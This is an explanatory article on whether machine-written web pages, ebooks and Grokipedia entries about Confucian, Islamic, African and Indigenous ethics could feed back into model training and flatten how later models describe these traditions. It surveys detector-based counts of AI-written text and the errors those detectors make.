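# AI-generated web text about moral traditions and its return into training data

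## How text about a moral tradition could travel from one model to the next

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting what comes next. People now use them to write explainers, listicles, books and encyclopedia entries about ethics, including the ethics of Confucian, Islamic, African and Indigenous communities. Developers train new models largely on text from the web, so the output of earlier models can end up in the training data of later ones. If an earlier model described a tradition too narrowly, a later one may repeat that description. Whether this happens in practice is an open question, and no published study appears to have followed a single tradition through this whole process.

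### Pretraining and web crawls

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in building a language model. The model receives a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers repeat this over a very large body of text, called the corpus. In symbols, training lowers the average of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}$ are the tokens before it.

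A model does best on this measure when its probabilities match the proportions in the corpus. Suppose the words "Confucians believe that people are born" appear a thousand times in the corpus, followed by "good" in 900 cases and "selfish" in 100. The ideal model gives "good" a probability of 0.9, though the proportion of Confucians who have held that belief may be quite different.

A model's range more plausibly narrows when it generates text than when it learns to predict the next token. If a program always picks the most likely token, a word with a nine-in-ten chance appears every time. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that next-token prediction itself favours likely continuations and smooths over rare ones. This is a little too simple, because a model that dropped the "selfish" tenth would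 score worse in training. Later tuning can also reduce variety. Sourati and colleagues cite research in which reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage that rewards the answers people rate highly, reduced the stylistic variety of a model's writing.

Much of the text for pretraining comes from web crawls, which are automated copies of large parts of the web. A program opens a page, saves it, and follows its links to other pages, where it does the same. The best-known crawls come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007. Its archive goes back to 2008 and holds more than 10 petabytes. It releases a new crawl about once a month, typically with more than two billion pages, and anyone can download it for free. The organisation says 64% of large language models have been trained on its data.

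No crawl captures the whole web, and Common Crawl describes each of its monthly archives as a sample, so a page can be online for a long time without entering one. Skrenta (2026) wrote in Common Crawl's *Q2 2026 Update* that large web datasets often overlook some languages and that the organisation was working to support them better. Developers then filter the crawled pages, removing duplicates, spam and pages they judge to be of poor quality.

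### Four links: writing, publication, selection, training

The writing link holds if models describe a tradition in a skewed or narrowed way. Researchers can test this by prompting models and comparing the answers with what scholars and adherents say. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025) reports a related test for places, in which a model described 50 cities 50 times each and crowdworkers marked the themes in the 2,500 descriptions. Culture came up in 21% of the descriptions of African cities, less often than for cities in Europe, North America or Latin America. Economic conditions came up in 20%, more often than for any other continent. Cities are a rough proxy for cultures and a rougher one for moral traditions, and the test does not show whether anyone publishes such descriptions.

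Crawlers can't copy an answer that stays in a private chat, so somebody has to publish it in a blog, an online encyclopedia or a book. The evidence here consists of counts and individual cases, and both require some way of telling machine-written text from the rest. Counts will miss the feedback loop that Sourati and colleagues describe, in which human writers absorb the habits of the models they use. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) builds a method of evaluation around this kind of feedback between machines, societies and people. Someone who learns about Confucius from a chatbot and later writes an article unaided may carry the chatbot's version onto the web. An AI detector, which estimates from linguistic patterns whether a text is machine-written, should not flag the article, because a person wrote it.

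A page is selected for training only if a crawler reaches it and the developers' filters let it through. The main evidence on this step comes from documents about how developers assemble training sets. The most important quantity is the machine share, the fraction of the training text on a subject that is machine-written. Suppose a popular subject has a million human-written pages and 10,000 machine-written ones, while a small tradition has 2,000 of each. The machine share is about 1% for the popular subject and 50% for the small tradition, even though the popular subject has five times as many machine-written pages. The machine share for the web as a whole is therefore a poor guide to the share for any one tradition.

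The training link holds if a model trained on the admitted text writes about the tradition differently from one trained without it. Resemblance between an old model and a new one can't establish this, because both learned from many of the same human-written books and pages and would share habits even if no machine-written text had passed between them. To isolate the effect of machine-written text, researchers have to train models on corpora that differ only in that text. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, argues more broadly that tests of a finished model do not explain where in the pipeline a cultural distortion entered. It calls for causal studies that connect training choices to what models later write about communities.

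The loop exists only if all four links hold for the same tradition. Good evidence that models misdescribe Islamic law and good evidence that travel blogs are full of machine-written text do not together show a loop for either subject. If one link fails, the loop stops, but the other links can still do harm. A one-sided answer misleads its reader even if no crawler ever copies it. The links can also vary in strength. Even if models write about a tradition from a much narrower range of views, the effect on the next model could be very small if filters reject most of the pages or new human writing outweighs them.

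### What there is to represent in a moral tradition

We need some idea of what a tradition contains to judge whether a model has narrowed it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave an influential answer in *After Virtue* (1981). He defines a living tradition as "an historically extended, socially embodied argument", partly about the goods that make the tradition what it is (quoted in Ramos, *Tradition as "Bearer of Reason" in Alasdair MacIntyre's Moral Inquiry*). People pursue those goods across generations. "Socially embodied" means that they carry on the argument in shared practices and institutions as well as in books.

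MacIntyre holds that traditions in good health "embody continuities of conflict". In a passage that Waggish's blog post *alasdair macintyre on tradition* reprints, he says that when a university, a farm or a hospital carries a tradition, its common life consists in good part of a continuous argument over what a university ought to be, or what good farming or good medicine is. He was writing against the view, which he associated with the followers of Edmund Burke, that tradition is stable and opposed to reason and conflict.

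Alasdair MacIntyre did not think all moral views were equally valid. *Alasdair MacIntyre's Tradition-Constituted Inquiry*, a chapter of the book *The Limits of Liberalism*, gives a second definition of a tradition, from MacIntyre's *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988). It defines a tradition as an argument in which people define and redefine certain fundamental agreements, both in conflict with outsiders who reject them and in internal debate over what they mean and what justifies them. Without a shared background, the insiders would have nothing to disagree about. The chapter also describes three stages in a tradition's development. At first, nobody has questioned the founding texts and authorities. Then their inadequacies come to light, and finally adherents respond by reformulating what they inherited. Because a tradition changes in this way, an account drawn from one period can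 misdescribe another.

On this view, a moral tradition is a body of ethical teaching and practice carried by a community that argues over it across generations. A reading is one of the rival positions within the tradition, such as the ruling of one Islamic school of law. Within-tradition variation is the range of readings and how much support each has. If the argument is part of the tradition, an account that reports only one outcome leaves out part of it. The level of support matters too, because an account that gives a fringe reading the same weight as a nearly universal one overstates the disagreement.

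MacIntyre developed this definition for European moral thought, above all the line from Aristotle to Thomas Aquinas, so applying it to Confucian or Yoruba ethics already means describing them from outside. Some adherents would say that their teaching is a settled revelation or an ancestral inheritance, and that those who dispute it are simply wrong. The definition can still apply, because it requires only that people who share a teaching disagree about what it demands and think the disagreement important. If a community really has settled a question, there is no variation in its answers for a model to lose.

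### Four faults in one short entry

Complaints about how models describe traditions often fail to distinguish between factual error, omission, flattening and dominant-culture framing. The following invented listicle entry contains all four.

> 4. Confucianism. Confucius wrote the *Analects* around 500 BC to show people how to live well. Confucians believe that everyone is born good and that self-cultivation brings this goodness out. The main virtues are kindness, honesty and respect for parents. Confucianism is less a religion than an ancient self-help plan in which people work on themselves first, and success at home and in their careers follows.

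The factual error is the claim that Confucius wrote the *Analects*, which later followers compiled. Anyone with a reference book can find and correct the mistake.

The entry also leaves out ritual (*li*), the forms of proper conduct from mourning and court ceremony to everyday courtesy, which Confucians have generally treated as central. Criticizing the entry for this requires a standard for what it should include, since any entry of this length leaves out nearly everything.

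Flattening presents one reading of a tradition as the whole and loses the variation within it. "Confucians believe that everyone is born good" is roughly the position of Mencius, but Xunzi, another major early Confucian, held that human nature is bad. Leaving out Xunzi could also be called an omission, but it needs a different repair from leaving out ritual, because ritual is part of the teaching and Xunzi's view is one side of an argument among Confucians. A writer could expand the entry to ten pages, with a full treatment of ritual, and still present Mencius's view as that of all Confucians.

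Dominant-culture framing means describing a tradition through the categories and concerns of the culture that supplies most of the text, chiefly the English-speaking West. The contrast between a religion and a self-help plan comes from modern English-language bookselling, as does the promise about careers. "Kindness" is a milder case, a thin everyday word for *ren*, which translators also render as benevolence or humaneness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* quotes a passage in which MacIntyre describes a central trait of modernity as the confidence that any text must be translatable into the language modernity's adherents speak. Some borrowing of categories is unavoidable when explaining anything to outsiders. It becomes a fault when the borrowed categories displace the ones the tradition's adherents use. Judging when that has happened takes people who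 know the tradition from inside, and they may disagree.

Qadri and colleagues use a coarser division between omission, where a culture does not appear at all, and simplification, where it appears in only one dimension. Their simplification covers both flattening and framing. Separating the two is useful for moral traditions because a text can have one fault without the other. A careful English essay might describe the quarrel between Mencius and Xunzi in full but treat it throughout as a contribution to Western debates about virtue. A devotional pamphlet that uses only a tradition's own terms might acknowledge just one school.

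### How an accurate account can still flatten

Suppose an editor revises the entry to read: "Mencius, an early Confucian, taught that people are born with the beginnings of goodness. Self-cultivation helps it grow." A fact-checker who takes the sentences one at a time will pass both. A reader new to the subject will still think this is what Confucians hold, because nothing in the text suggests that any of them disagreed. Checking each sentence for truth misses this flattening, which depends on which sentences the writer chose and how much space each reading got.

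Sometimes the narrowing is invisible even in a whole text. In a second test, Qadri and colleagues collected 280 travel recommendations from a language model, using prompts that named an interest such as art, museums or spirituality. Whenever an answer named a city in Northern Europe, it was London, and Paris made up 94% of the mentions for Western Europe. London is a good suggestion for a traveller who likes museums, and no single answer contains a mistake. Similarly, a thousand short introductions to ethics might each have a decent reason to lead with Mencius, but Xunzi would hardly appear in the collection as a whole. The collection matters for the loop because a model learns from the proportions across its corpus.

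Saying that something is missing still requires a view of what should have been there. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, define erasure as the de-emphasis of some target in a text, relative to an alternative text that would do less to reproduce an undesirable social or historical pattern. The critic has to name the target, the alternative, the pattern and the "base knowledge", which is the information one could fairly expect the text to reflect. For the repaired entry, the target might be the Confucians who denied that people are born good, and the pattern might be a habit of presenting non-Western traditions as if all their members agreed. A suitable alternative of the same length would be "Confucians have disagreed since antiquity about whether people are born good." The complaint is fair because this sentence fits in the same space. If no version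 of that length could do better, the format would be at fault.

The base knowledge can include more than a model's training text. Liu and colleagues describe a general question-answering system trained only on English. Users who ask it about non-Western traditions may still expect it to draw on knowledge written in other languages. If an interpretation rarely appears in the English corpus, that explains why a model leaves it out, but it does not show that the answer is adequate.

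### The record before language models

Long before language models, outsiders wrote much of the English-language literature on these traditions. James Legge, who translated the Confucian classics into English in the nineteenth century, was a Scottish missionary. Qadri and colleagues cite critical work on early twentieth-century colonists, academics and missionaries, whose stories of African primitiveness helped maintain colonial rule. They connect their own results to what the novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie calls a "single story", one simple narrative attached to a whole people. They add that more varied writing from these societies exists, and ask whether models have trained on it or learned effectively from it.

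A model trained only on human-written text could thus give a skewed account of African or Confucian ethics by reproducing the skew in its sources, so a skew in a current model is weak evidence for the loop. Entrenchment occurs when a framing becomes more common or harder to displace because models trained on it reproduce it. It would appear as a change from this original skew, with outsiders' categories becoming more common, or minority readings less common, as machine-written text enters the corpus.

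## Counts of machine-written pages and books

Several research groups and firms have run AI detectors over large samples of the web and of Amazon's book catalogue to measure how much machine-written text is being published. Nearly all of these counts combine every subject, and only one gives separate results for each religious tradition.

### The whole web

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language web pages in a July 2026 sample. The researchers took 10,000 random pages from each of 49 Common Crawl archives made between January 2021 and July 2026, 490,000 pages in all, and ran the text through Open Pangram, a detector that anyone can download. It scores each text from 0 (fully human-written) to 1 (fully machine-written). They counted a page as showing signs of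 AI authorship if it scored at least 0.2, so the count includes pages that a person wrote and a model then substantially edited.

In the 2026 samples, 9.35% of .com pages showed signs of AI authorship, compared with 4.59% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. Commercial pages therefore showed these signs roughly ten times as often as pages from American universities, though the ratio is imprecise because 1% of the .edu sample is only about 16 pages.

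Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, got a much higher figure from the same archive. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026, and estimated that a model had written or revised text on 24% of pages in the August 2026 crawl. For English pages, the estimate was 32.8%, more than three times what Pew found a month earlier. Growth also sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since then.

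Visokay and colleagues also grouped sites by how many well-connected sites link to them. In the most central group, which includes Harvard, Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained machine-written text. In the least central group, mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, 27.5% did. If pages about ethics follow the general pattern, a university's page on Mencius is probably human-written, and a wellness company's list of Confucian life lessons is less likely to be. This is only a guess based on the type of site, since the study did not sort pages by subject.

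### New pages, new sites and new articles

When Pew Research Center's researchers looked only at pages published after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 10% to 35%. They could do this only for pages with a publication date in their code. According to Pew's methodology for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, these pages made up 10% to 15% of each sample and are not a random subset of the web.

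For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled new websites from August 2022 to May 2025, retrieved the oldest copy of each from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, and ran the text through the commercial detector Pangram v3, according to an account on index.vn. By mid-2025, 35% of newly published sites contained text that a model had written or helped to write.

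Dolezal and colleagues then tested six common fears about AI-generated web text and found support for two. Astrobobo's *AI text now comprises 35% of new web content* (2026) lists these as lower semantic diversity, meaning that texts were more alike in content, and a more positive tone. The researchers found no rise in verifiable falsehoods and no drop in source citation.

Among the web counts, the result on semantic diversity is the most relevant to flattening. But it is a correlation across the whole web, and could arise because people now publish more sites of a few similar kinds, such as company blogs. Nobody appears to have tested whether pages on a single subject have become more alike. The result on falsehoods does not rule out flattening, since a flattened account can be free of false statements.

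The highest figure comes from Graphite, a digital marketing agency. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* reports that Graphite took 55,400 English-language articles and listicles from Common Crawl, each at least 100 words long and dated between January 2020 and March 2026. It ran them through three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks) and counted an article if the detectors attributed most of its text to AI writing or assistance. The share was 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, and it has stayed at about half since early 2025. Graphite also claims that AI-generated content is often as good as human writing or better, a view that suits its marketing business but doesn't directly affect the count.

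In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) applied a stricter test to 15 pages from each of 117,069 English-language sites. They counted a site only if models had written most of its prose with little human input, which excluded sites whose owners wrote the text and had a model polish it. Among sites whose earliest sampled page dated from late 2022, 2.0% met the test. The share was 25.0% for the first half of 2025 and 20.9% for January to July 2026. They suspect that the drop came from newer models that their detector could not recognise.

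### Why the figures differ

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from the age of the pages, since a crawl includes many written before chatbots existed. Pew's two figures are consistent if about 29% of pages date from after ChatGPT's release, because 35% of 29% is about 10%. Before filtering, a training set drawn from a whole crawl would have a machine-written share closer to 10% than to 35%. The share would be higher if developers favoured recent pages.

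Graphite counted only pages that its software classified as articles or listicles, which excluded shop pages, forums and contact pages, among others. Its figure is therefore a bad estimate for the web as a whole, but perhaps a better one for the explainers and lists through which many readers encounter Confucian or Islamic ethics. Because the sample covers articles on every subject, it does not establish that half of those explainers and lists are machine-written.

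Graphite found a plateau in the machine-written share of new articles, while Visokay and colleagues found that the share in the whole archive is rising faster. The archive's share is well below half, so it will keep rising if half of new articles are machine-written. This does not explain why the rise has become faster, but the extra growth may come from kinds of page that Graphite excluded.

### How detector error changes a count

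A detector makes two kinds of mistake. It flags some human-written pages, and it misses some machine-written ones. Call the true machine-written share $p$, the proportion of machine-written pages that the detector catches $s$, and the proportion of human-written pages that it wrongly flags $f$. The share it flags in total is then

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

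Pew's figures give a rough value for $f$. Open Pangram flagged about 1.07% of .com pages in 2021 and 2022, when there was very little machine-written text to find. If that is its false-positive rate and it misses no machine-written pages, the 9.35% it flagged in 2026 corresponds to a true share of (9.35 − 1.07)/(100 − 1.07), or about 8.4%. But it probably misses some. Visokay and colleagues found that it caught 72% of machine-written texts in one large English benchmark. If it did as well on Pew's pages, the true .com share would be about 11.7%.

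False alarms matter most where machine-written text is scarce. The detector flagged about 0.5% of .edu pages before ChatGPT and 1.03% in 2026, so around half of the recent flags may be errors. In a similar example from He and Govindan, if 5% of sites are mostly machine-written and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about a sixth of the sites it flags will be human-written. To reduce such errors, they judge 15 pages of a site together, which lowered the share of wrongly flagged sites to 0.12% in their tests.

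Even if Pew's detector caught only 72% of machine-written pages, the same correction would raise Pew's figure from 10% to about 13%, well below the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English pages. Other differences in method must account for the rest. Visokay and colleagues counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which excludes login screens and navigation pages. They also seem to have run Open Pangram at a more sensitive setting, because it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, against about 1% in Pew's samples. They subtract those false alarms statistically, but a more sensitive setting may also catch lightly edited pages that Pew's threshold misses. It is unclear how much each difference contributes, so the safest estimate is that between a tenth and a third of English pages now contain machine-written text.

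Error rates also depend on what a page is about. He and Govindan used Binoculars, a detector that measures how predictable a text is to a language model. The human-written sites it wrongly flagged included one that hosts the Bible. The Bible appears so often in training data that language models predict its wording easily, and the detector treats predictable wording as a sign of machine authorship. Pages that quote the Qur'an at length in a standard translation, or the *Analects* in James Legge's translation, might cause the same error. Nobody seems to have measured a false-alarm rate for religious or philosophical pages, so a count of machine-written text on these subjects could be far too high.

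The figure could also be far too low, because free detectors are missing text from newer models. He and Govindan built test sites with models released in 2026, and their method identified none of those written by GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's paid detector correctly classified all 1,320 pages in a separate test, half of them from sites made with a current AI website builder. But He and Govindan estimate that checking 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000 with Pangram, compared with about $300 with Binoculars. Graphite's earlier work made the detector it used, Surfer, look more reliable than it is. Briefly's *The web is still mostly written by humans, study finds* reports that Surfer missed only 0.6% of machine-written articles. Graphite had generated those test articles itself with a single model, GPT-4o, whereas the web contains text from many models, often edited by a person.

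### Text in other languages

Much of the writing on these traditions is in Arabic, Chinese, Swahili and other languages in which detectors are much weaker. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 17.0% of pages with no English contain machine-written text, about half the rate for English. But the detector Open Pangram caught only 36% of the machine-written texts in their multilingual benchmark. At that rate, for every 100 machine-written pages it correctly flags, there are about 275 in total. If it caught 71%, as Pangram's newest commercial detector did on the same texts, the total would be about 141.

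The benchmark covers few languages, and its machine-written examples come from models of around 2023. More than half of the non-English pages in the sample were in languages that appear in none of the researchers' test sets, and they warn against applying the 36% to any particular language. The 17.0% figure is a reasonable estimate of the average across all languages other than English, but it is almost no guide to Arabic pages on Islamic law or Yoruba pages on good character.

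Open Pangram flagged as machine-written 28.5% of pre-2022 pages that mix English with another language, though presumably people wrote nearly all of them. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them more than the writing did. An English commentary printed beside an Arabic or Chinese text could fall into this group, so a simple count of flagged pages could exaggerate the machine-written share of writing that stays close to a tradition's own words.

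### AI-typical vocabulary across languages

Another approach tracks changes in word use rather than judging individual pages. Bestvater and colleagues counted 27 words and phrases that models use unusually often, among them "delve", "tapestry" and "testament". On pages published after ChatGPT's release, these terms rose from about 12 uses per 10,000 words in early 2023 to about 26 in early 2024. They have stayed near that level since, while the share of .com pages flagged by Pew's detector has more than doubled. Such word lists probably go out of date as models change and writers learn to delete the best-known terms.

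Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, built a separate word list for each language. He took up to 100,000 news sentences per language from 2020 and 2021, gave the first half of each to GPT-4.1-mini, and compared the model's continuation with the journalist's second half. He scored each word by the logarithm of the ratio between its frequency in the model's continuations and its frequency in the journalists'. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the journalists'.

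Many of the overused words had the same meaning across languages. Verbs for emphasising or highlighting were among the top 200 in 24 of the 34 languages, and nouns for importance or priority in 20. Juzek then checked whether the 20 most overused words in each language had become more common in real news between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. They had in 26 languages. On average, use of the words rose by 15.1%, while use of a comparison set of ordinary words fell by 4.5%. The largest increases were in Romanian (89%) and German (71%). Use fell in Persian (33%), Japanese (30%) and Korean (22%).

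These changes are consistent with the idea that models' habits, perhaps learned mainly from English, are spreading into other languages, but they don't prove it. The mix of news sources in the collection changes from year to year, and Juzek had no information to correct for this. He also notes that journalists may pick up the words from reading machine-written text and then use them in articles written without a model. The evidence about moral traditions is even more indirect, because word counts don't show whether an article describes a tradition accurately. An article that uses "emphasize" repeatedly can still report the disagreements between Islamic schools of law correctly. The collection includes Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Persian, but its only language that developed in sub-Saharan Africa is Afrikaans, and it includes no Indigenous languages of the Americas or Australia.

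### Second-language writers

Many people who know a tradition from inside write about it in English as a second or third language. Juzek cites earlier research in which AI detectors were biased against non-native writers of English. If that bias persists in current detectors, a count of machine-written English pages on African or Islamic ethics would include some pages written by people. Using these detectors to clean training sets would do more lasting damage, because it would remove some insiders' own accounts.

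Some flags on such writers will be correct, though. Juzek also cites research on scientific papers which found that AI-typical words had spread most among authors at universities in non-English-speaking countries. This is probably because people use chatbots to correct their English. A Nigerian philosopher who drafts an essay on Yoruba ethics and has a model fix the grammar has produced machine-edited text, which Visokay and colleagues would count. The content is still the philosopher's, unless the model changed it along with the grammar. High counts of machine-edited text are therefore weaker evidence of narrowed content than equally high counts of text a model wrote from a one-line prompt.

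A detector can't settle whether a particular text was written by a machine. Visokay and colleagues describe a dispute from October 2026 over the Caine Prize for African Writing. Days after the award, the organisers put the winning story under review because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI, and the organisers had reached no conclusion when the researchers wrote their paper.

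### Books on Amazon

Machine writing has spread further in new ebooks than on the web. In the working paper *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, the economists Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) used Amazon's search results to count new English-language ebooks. Monthly releases were about 100,000 until mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. The economists ran Pangram's detector on previews of about 1,000 words from 48,193 of the books, and counted a book as an AI book unless the detector classified the preview as fully human. The AI share was close to zero through 2022, then rose to 30% during 2023 and 45% during 2024, and passed 60% during 2025.

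They also estimated the AI share without a detector, by attributing all the growth in releases since 2022 to AI. A tripling, for example, would mean that two of every three new books were AI books. These estimates were close to the detector's, which makes a large detector error unlikely, although the method assumes that human output would otherwise have stayed level. The surge does not appear in American copyright registrations or in the number of ISBNs, the standard codes that publishers assign to books. It seems to consist mostly of self-published ebooks on Amazon.

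Few people read these books. AI books in the sample had an average of 5.9 customer ratings, compared with 81.9 for other books. Part of the difference is that AI books are newer and have had less time to collect ratings. After adjusting for age and category, Reimers and Waldfogel still found that AI books received about 61% fewer ratings. Low readership limits how many people the books mislead directly, but it would not limit their effect on a model trained on them, because books of the same length contribute the same number of tokens however many readers they have. It is less certain whether such books reach training sets, since a web crawler can't buy an ebook, though it may be able to copy the public sales page.

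Among the paper's 30 Amazon categories, Religion and Spirituality had the eleventh-lowest AI share from 2023 to 2025. Its busiest month in 2025 had 2.3 times as many releases as its busiest month in 2022. Self-help, which may also include popular books on Stoic or Confucian living, grew 5.3-fold and ranked among the seven categories with the highest AI shares. The paper's chart of category shares gives no exact percentages, and its categories do not include philosophy or separate one religion from another.

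### The one count by religion

Originality.ai, a firm that sells an AI detector, has published the only count that separates religious traditions. It scanned 2,034 English-language books, most published between January and June 2026 (Fraiman, 2026, *63% of All Religious Books on Amazon are Likely AI-Written*). The detector scored a preview of each book from 0 to 100 and flagged the 1,272 books that scored 50 or more as likely AI. The rate was 78% for witchcraft, 76% for Hinduism and 74% for Taoism. Islam, Judaism and the three main branches of Christianity all fell between 51% and 63%, and Satanism had the lowest rate at 22%.

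The headline is broader than the scan, which covered recent releases rather than all religious books on Amazon. The firm included only books available in paperback with an average review of four stars or more. Reimers and Waldfogel found that AI books get lower star ratings, so this rule may have removed a larger share of AI books than human ones and made the rate too low. On the other hand, a company that sells detectors benefits when AI text looks common, and Fraiman gives no false-alarm rate for religious prose. The firm's detector might mistake a reprint of an old translation of the *Bhagavad Gita* or the *Daodejing* for AI text, as Binoculars did with the Bible site.

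Some of the samples were also small, with 61 books on Taoism and only 15 on Sikhism. The 74% figure for Taoism has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, so its difference from the overall rate could be partly chance. The figure for Hinduism is more reliable because it is based on nearly 300 books.

The scan does not show which readings of a tradition the books present. Originality.ai also ran the previews through its own fact-checking software, which marked more than half of the checkable claims in books on Buddhism as potentially false. Fraiman calls that tool "by no means definitive".

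The count had no category for Confucian, African or Indigenous traditions. The firm chose from Amazon's existing subcategories, keeping those with enough new books and a recognised identity as a distinct religion. Booksellers often shelve Confucian ethics under philosophy, and African and Indigenous teachings may be scattered across history, anthropology and general spirituality. Any count based on a shop's categories will have trouble covering traditions that the shop does not treat as religions.

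### The missing count of web pages

There appears to be no published count of machine-written web pages on Confucian, Islamic, African or Indigenous ethics. The existing samples can't easily supply one, because a random draw of 10,000 English pages would include very few on Confucian ethics and quite possibly none on Yoruba ethics. Encyclopedias such as Wikipedia and Grokipedia need to be examined separately, because other sites copy from them.

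To produce such a count, researchers would have to collect pages by subject and measure how often the detector wrongly flags pages on the same subject from before 2022. Visokay and colleagues already measure these false alarms by language and type of site. Researchers would also need to distinguish pages that a model wrote from pages that a person wrote and a model corrected. For a tradition with only a few hundred pages online, asking the people who run the sites might be simplest.

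## Cases: encyclopedias, small-language Wikipedias and invented teachers

Individual cases give some idea of what machine-written text contains and what happens to it after publication, which page counts do not show. The largest case is Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by a language model.

### Grokipedia and Wikipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, which Musk considers politically biased. The company's language model, Grok, writes the articles and chooses the citations. Readers can suggest corrections but can't edit the articles. Law (2026), in *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, counted 737,930 pages on the site using data from Ahrefs, the search-marketing firm he works for. Grok had been adding almost 6,000 pages a day.

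For *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (2025), Yasseri and Mohammadi took the 20,000 most-edited pages of English Wikipedia and found a Grokipedia article to match 17,790 of them. They compared each pair on eight measures of similarity. Several of these count the words, or the runs of two or three words, that both articles use. Another converts each article into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists $u$ and $v$:

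$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Two articles with the same meaning should score close to 1. The average was 0.86, which indicates less similarity than it seems to, because unrelated articles also score fairly high on this kind of measure. In a separate sample of 10,000 pairs, Law found an average of 0.79 for articles on the same topic and about 0.62 when he paired Grokipedia articles with random Wikipedia pages.

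When Yasseri and Mohammadi combined their measures into one score, the article pairs fell into two groups. About a third of the Grokipedia articles stayed close to Wikipedia. Grok had extensively rewritten the other 66%, according to *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026), Trinity College Dublin's announcement of the research's publication in PNAS. The rewritten articles are longer and more complex, with fewer references for their length.

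In the close copies, Grok has hardly narrowed Wikipedia's account of a tradition. But a corpus that includes both sites will contain that account twice, with any omissions repeated. If a Wikipedia editor later adds a missing school of thought, the copy will lack it until Grok revises the article.

The rewritten articles are more likely to differ in how they describe a tradition, and religion is one of the subjects in which Yasseri and Mohammadi found the least similarity. They also used a public dataset of media bias to compare the average political leaning of the news outlets cited in each pair of articles. Close copies showed almost no difference. Rewritten Grokipedia articles tended to cite outlets further to the right than Wikipedia did, especially on religion and history, although the outlets they cited most were still mainly left-leaning.

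This result provides little direct evidence about moral traditions. A left–right score for newspapers can't distinguish one Islamic school of law from another, and an article that cites mostly scholarly books has few sources to score. A change of outlets could still affect framing. For instance, an article on Islam might draw more on reporting about immigration and terrorism and less on jurists' arguments. Yasseri and Mohammadi note that their similarity measures do not capture framing or factual accuracy. Two articles on Confucianism could have nearly identical embeddings even if only one mentioned Xunzi.

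### What Grokipedia cites

In *Epistemic Substitution*, Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026) sorted nearly 600,000 citations from 1,000 pairs of heavily edited articles into eight types of source. Grokipedia relied proportionally less than Wikipedia on academic work and journalism, and more on user-generated content and publications by think tanks and non-governmental organisations. The differences held across broad topics, though their size varied.

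An article with fewer academic sources may miss minority readings that only specialists have written about. But the eight source types do not measure quality. A report by an Indigenous organisation would probably count as an NGO publication, and an imam's personal blog as user-generated content. Where outsiders wrote most of the academic literature on a tradition, such sources could better reflect what its adherents believe.

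It depends on which blogs and organisations Grok picks as sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, analysed a nearly complete copy of Grokipedia soon after its launch. Compared with Wikipedia, it cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors rate as generally unreliable or have blacklisted. Its citations included dozens to sites such as Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and the conspiracy site Infowars.

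The studies differ on how densely Grokipedia cites its sources. Law counted an average of 68 external links in the reference sections of Grokipedia pages and 40 in those of Wikipedia pages. Grokipedia's pages were only 13% longer, so they had more links per word, whereas Yasseri and Mohammadi found fewer references per word. Part of the difference is probably due to the samples, since Law chose pairs at random and Yasseri and Mohammadi used Wikipedia's most-edited pages, where volunteers have had years to add references. Counting links also misses the printed books that Wikipedia cites without linking to them. Entries on small traditions are rarely among the most edited, so Law's sample may be the better guide to them.

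### Disagreement in the two encyclopedias

The finding closest to flattening comes from articles about politics. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of political neutrality, describes earlier research in which Grokipedia's articles were more laudatory than Wikipedia's and put less emphasis on conflict or controversy. If Grok treats a religious tradition the same way, it would give less space to the tradition's internal disputes. This is only a guess, because a model might handle a living politician differently from a medieval school of law.

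No published study appears to have compared the two encyclopedias' entries on a moral tradition to see which readings each one names. A researcher could do this fairly easily for Confucian ethics by listing the thinkers in each article, the position attributed to each thinker, and the number of words each thinker receives, then asking specialists what is missing. The comparison should cover the full articles, because Eibl and co-authors, cited by Mehdizadeh and colleagues, found that the two encyclopedias' articles become less alike in later sections, particularly on controversial topics.

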